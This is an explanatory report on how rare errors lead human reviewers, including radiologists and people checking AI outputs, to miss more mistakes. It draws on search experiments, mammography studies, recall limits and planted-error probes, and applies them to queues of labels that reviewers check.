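Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with pictures. In the original experiments, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, gives an example from Wolfe's later work with X-rays of luggage. A typical searcher misses about four weapons when 20 bags with weapons are mixed with 20 harmless ones, but eight or nine when the same 20 are mixed into a pile of 1,000.

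How often each kind of target appears also matters. In a phone game about spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers could therefore keep missing a rare kind of error even in a queue with a high overall yield.

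Searchers can miss more targets by becoming worse at telling targets from non-targets, or by demanding more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people mainly demanded more evidence when targets were rare. Their standard of evidence rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets apart changed by only 0.13, with a 95% interval that included zero. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

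It is partly sensible to require stronger evidence for changing a label when errors are rare. Suppose leaving a wrong label is as bad as changing a correct one. If half the labels in a queue are wrong, a reviewer should change a label whenever the evidence favours an error. If one in twenty is wrong, the reviewer should change a label only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to appear when the label is wrong as when it is correct. The reviewer would therefore change some doubtful labels in the first queue but leave the same labels alone in the second. This does harm if missing an error is much worse than making an unnecessary change, as it is in cancer screening.

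Lapses of attention may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses to such lapses.

### Radiologists and rare cancers

In the best test with professionals, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread these over nine months to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by every reader in the laboratory. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%),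 though that difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the share of cancers was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where they read what seemed to be real patients' cases. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

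*Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab based diagnostic imaging studies* reports five experiments with 20 radiologists each, in which the share of cancers made little difference to the AUROC. Evans and colleagues cite a similar result from David Gur's group. These results don't rule out an effect on reviewers, because AUROC measures only how well readers rank cases. It can stay the same while readers demand more evidence before reporting a cancer and so miss more cancers. Gur's group later reanalysed its data and found a change in confidence ratings that fits such a shift.

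### High cancer rates and AI marks

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied an error-rich queue and AI advice together. Three radiologists, working in pairs, read mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. They discussed suspicious cases. They first read the mammograms without AI, then at least six weeks later with a commercial system's scores and marks. The researchers compared the results with other radiologists' decisions on the same mammograms in ordinary screening.

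| | Ordinary screening | Study, no AI | Study, with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled (for AI alone, flagged) | 238 | 431 | 337 | 276 |
| With cancer, of 379 | 232 | 307 | 284 | 261 |
| Healthy, of 379 | 6 | 124 | 53 | 15 |

Without AI, the study radiologists recalled 75 more women with cancer and 118 more healthy women than the original readers had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and lowered their standard of evidence. However, the radiologists also lacked the earlier images and patient histories that the original readers had, and their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

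The AI marks moved the radiologists' decisions towards the system's own cut-off, which an earlier study had set to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. The radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women but also found 23 fewer cancers, because they missed 39 that they had found before and found only 16 new ones. In individual readings, they added a suspicion only six times and dropped one 168 times, including 57 times when the woman had cancer.

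The same thing could happen in an office that shows reviewers the model's confidence. On the easy batch C, the fixed-percentage rule fills half the queue with labels at 98% confidence. A reviewer who sees that number may pass the one wrong label among them. In the San Francisco hospital, radiologists recalled more of the women the model had flagged, but those women were also more likely to have cancer.

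### A limit on recalls

Some managers limit how many cases reviewers may act on. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) had five experienced radiologists read the same 200 cases, 20 of them with cancer, in three sessions at least two months apart. They could recall as many cases as they liked in the first session, 30 in the second and 20 in the third. The counts below are calculated from the median results.

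| Limit on recalls | Women with cancer recalled, of 20 | Healthy women recalled, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 34 |
| 30 | 13 | 14 |
| 20 | 11 | 9 |

Under the first limit, the radiologists raised 20 fewer false alarms but missed three more cancers. Under the second, they avoided only five more false alarms and missed another two cancers. They were in effect applying a fixed-percentage rule to their own suspicions, and the later cuts removed suspicions that were better founded. An office that limits how many labels reviewers may change or pass to a specialist should expect a similar trade-off.

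Results from the session without a limit also weaken the comparison by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. Only 10% of the cases had cancer, yet the radiologists recalled a median of 25%, above the 10% that Australian guidelines suggest for a first screening. A laboratory setting may therefore make radiologists recall more women, even when cancers don't make up half the queue.

### How missed errors change the comparison

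Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers notice 90% of errors when half the labels in the queue are wrong, and 70% when one in twenty is wrong. Suppose also that they never change a correct label.

| Per 100 flagged labels | Wrong | Corrected | Left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are wrong | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| One in twenty is wrong | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The reviewers correct 90% of the wrong labels in the first kind of queue and 70% in the second. To correct 45 errors, they would have to read about 1,290 labels in the second kind, compared with 100 in the first.

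On batch D, the threshold rule flags all 48 errors and the fixed-percentage rule flags 30. If reviewers notice 70% of the errors the threshold rule flags, they correct about 34. The fixed-percentage rule has a yield of 30%, and linear interpolation between the two illustrative notice rates gives 81% for that yield, so reviewers correct about 24 of the 30 flagged errors. The threshold rule's lead shrinks from 18 errors flagged to about nine corrected, and the rule still takes 900 more reviews.

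*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the effect on SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target using AI flags alone. When they corrected all of them, 21 did. Raising the AI's detection rate from its low setting to perfect had the same effect, also increasing the number from 17 to 21.

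### People checking AI outputs

Recent experiments with AI-written material suggest that a notice rate of 90% is optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They rarely revised their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI's ratings or found them convincing, so an office should count reviewers' corrections rather than their objections.

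Showing people the model's uncertainty does not reliably help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept an answer.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
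|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, and showing scores for each step made them click a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%. The model was often confident when wrong, so better scores might have helped more. The experiment tested displayed scores, and a flag with only the words "check this" could have a different effect.

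Displays seem better at saving time than at improving accuracy. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten language-model answers, and highlights on the supporting facts made them faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

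### Long queues and little time

There is less evidence on the length of the queue. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes a study in which readers' performance seemed to change during long sessions. The study's researchers would expect a larger effect in real clinics if fading attention was the cause, but no effect if the readers were getting used to the test. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between searches with and without time limits, although the tasks with strict limits were often simpler.

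When checking means looking things up, reviewers with less time per item can miss many more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written drafts against company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted defects with one lookup per draft, 48% with three and 100% with nine. When told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose.

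Human reviewers may behave differently, but these rates show what can happen when reviewers get no extra time for a longer queue. On batch D, giving nine lookups to each of the 100 labels chosen by the fixed-percentage rule would take 900 lookups and catch all 30 errors. Giving one lookup to each of the 1,000 labels chosen by the threshold would take 1,000 lookups and catch about 15 of the 48 errors. Spreading lookups over a longer queue catches more errors when the extra labels contain many of them, as on batch B. With 900 lookups there, reviewers could give three to 200 of the 500 labels and one to each of the rest, and catch about 67 errors instead of the 50 caught with the shorter queue.

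### Planting known errors

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, an office could add deliberate errors to the review queue. Airports do something similar with software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the image was fake.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who searched for letters, with each target letter present in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. In an experiment with two target letters, the share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, adding displays with only one of the two letters did not help students find the other. Eye tracking suggested that the added targets drew students' eyes towards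 similar shapes but did not make them search more thoroughly.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of using searchers' time. In one, searchers worked in pairs on images, 4% of which contained targets. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was spent on images with planted targets, which raised the overall share with targets to 44%. Searchers found more real targets with planting but also raised more false alarms, and they did not become convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. They also review three earlier experiments that inserted short bursts of frequent targets. In all three, searchers needed less evidence to report a target. In two of them, with professional cell and baggage screeners, searchers also got better at telling targets from non-targets.

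Planting enough errors to change reviewers' expectations takes many extra reviews. To raise the share of wrong labels in a 100-label queue from 5% to 30%, an office would have to add about 36 wrong labels. At the illustrative notice rates, reviewers would then correct about 4.1 of the five real errors instead of 3.5. If the office used those 36 reviews to check released labels, 2% of which are wrong, reviewers would correct about 0.5 more errors than the original 3.5, nearly the same gain.

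Planting a few errors is easier to justify as a way to measure how often reviewers notice errors. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine quality checks, since the hospital knows the right answer for every inserted case. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, their notice rate is about 70%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 81%. A random audit can't supply this figure because it measures errors that never reached the queue. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the office must remove them before releasing the batch.

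### From images to text

Reading a long medical note for mistakes resembles searching an image, because the reviewer may never look closely at the sentence that contains one. When checking one label on one document, the reviewer already knows where to look and only has to judge the label. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on this kind of judgement in which the effect reversed. When one category became rare and people got no feedback, they began to put more doubtful cases into it. Reviewers who rarely see a wrong label, and never learn whether their changes were right, might start changing correct labels.

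Feedback after every decision strengthened the usual effect across the search experiments, so laboratory figures may overstate it for offices where reviewers get no feedback. The experiments on AI-written text compared displays or sizes of error, not queues with different shares of wrong outputs, so they don't settle the question. An office could test this on its own documents by planting similar errors in a short queue with many mistakes and a long queue with few, then comparing how many of the planted errors its reviewers correct in each.
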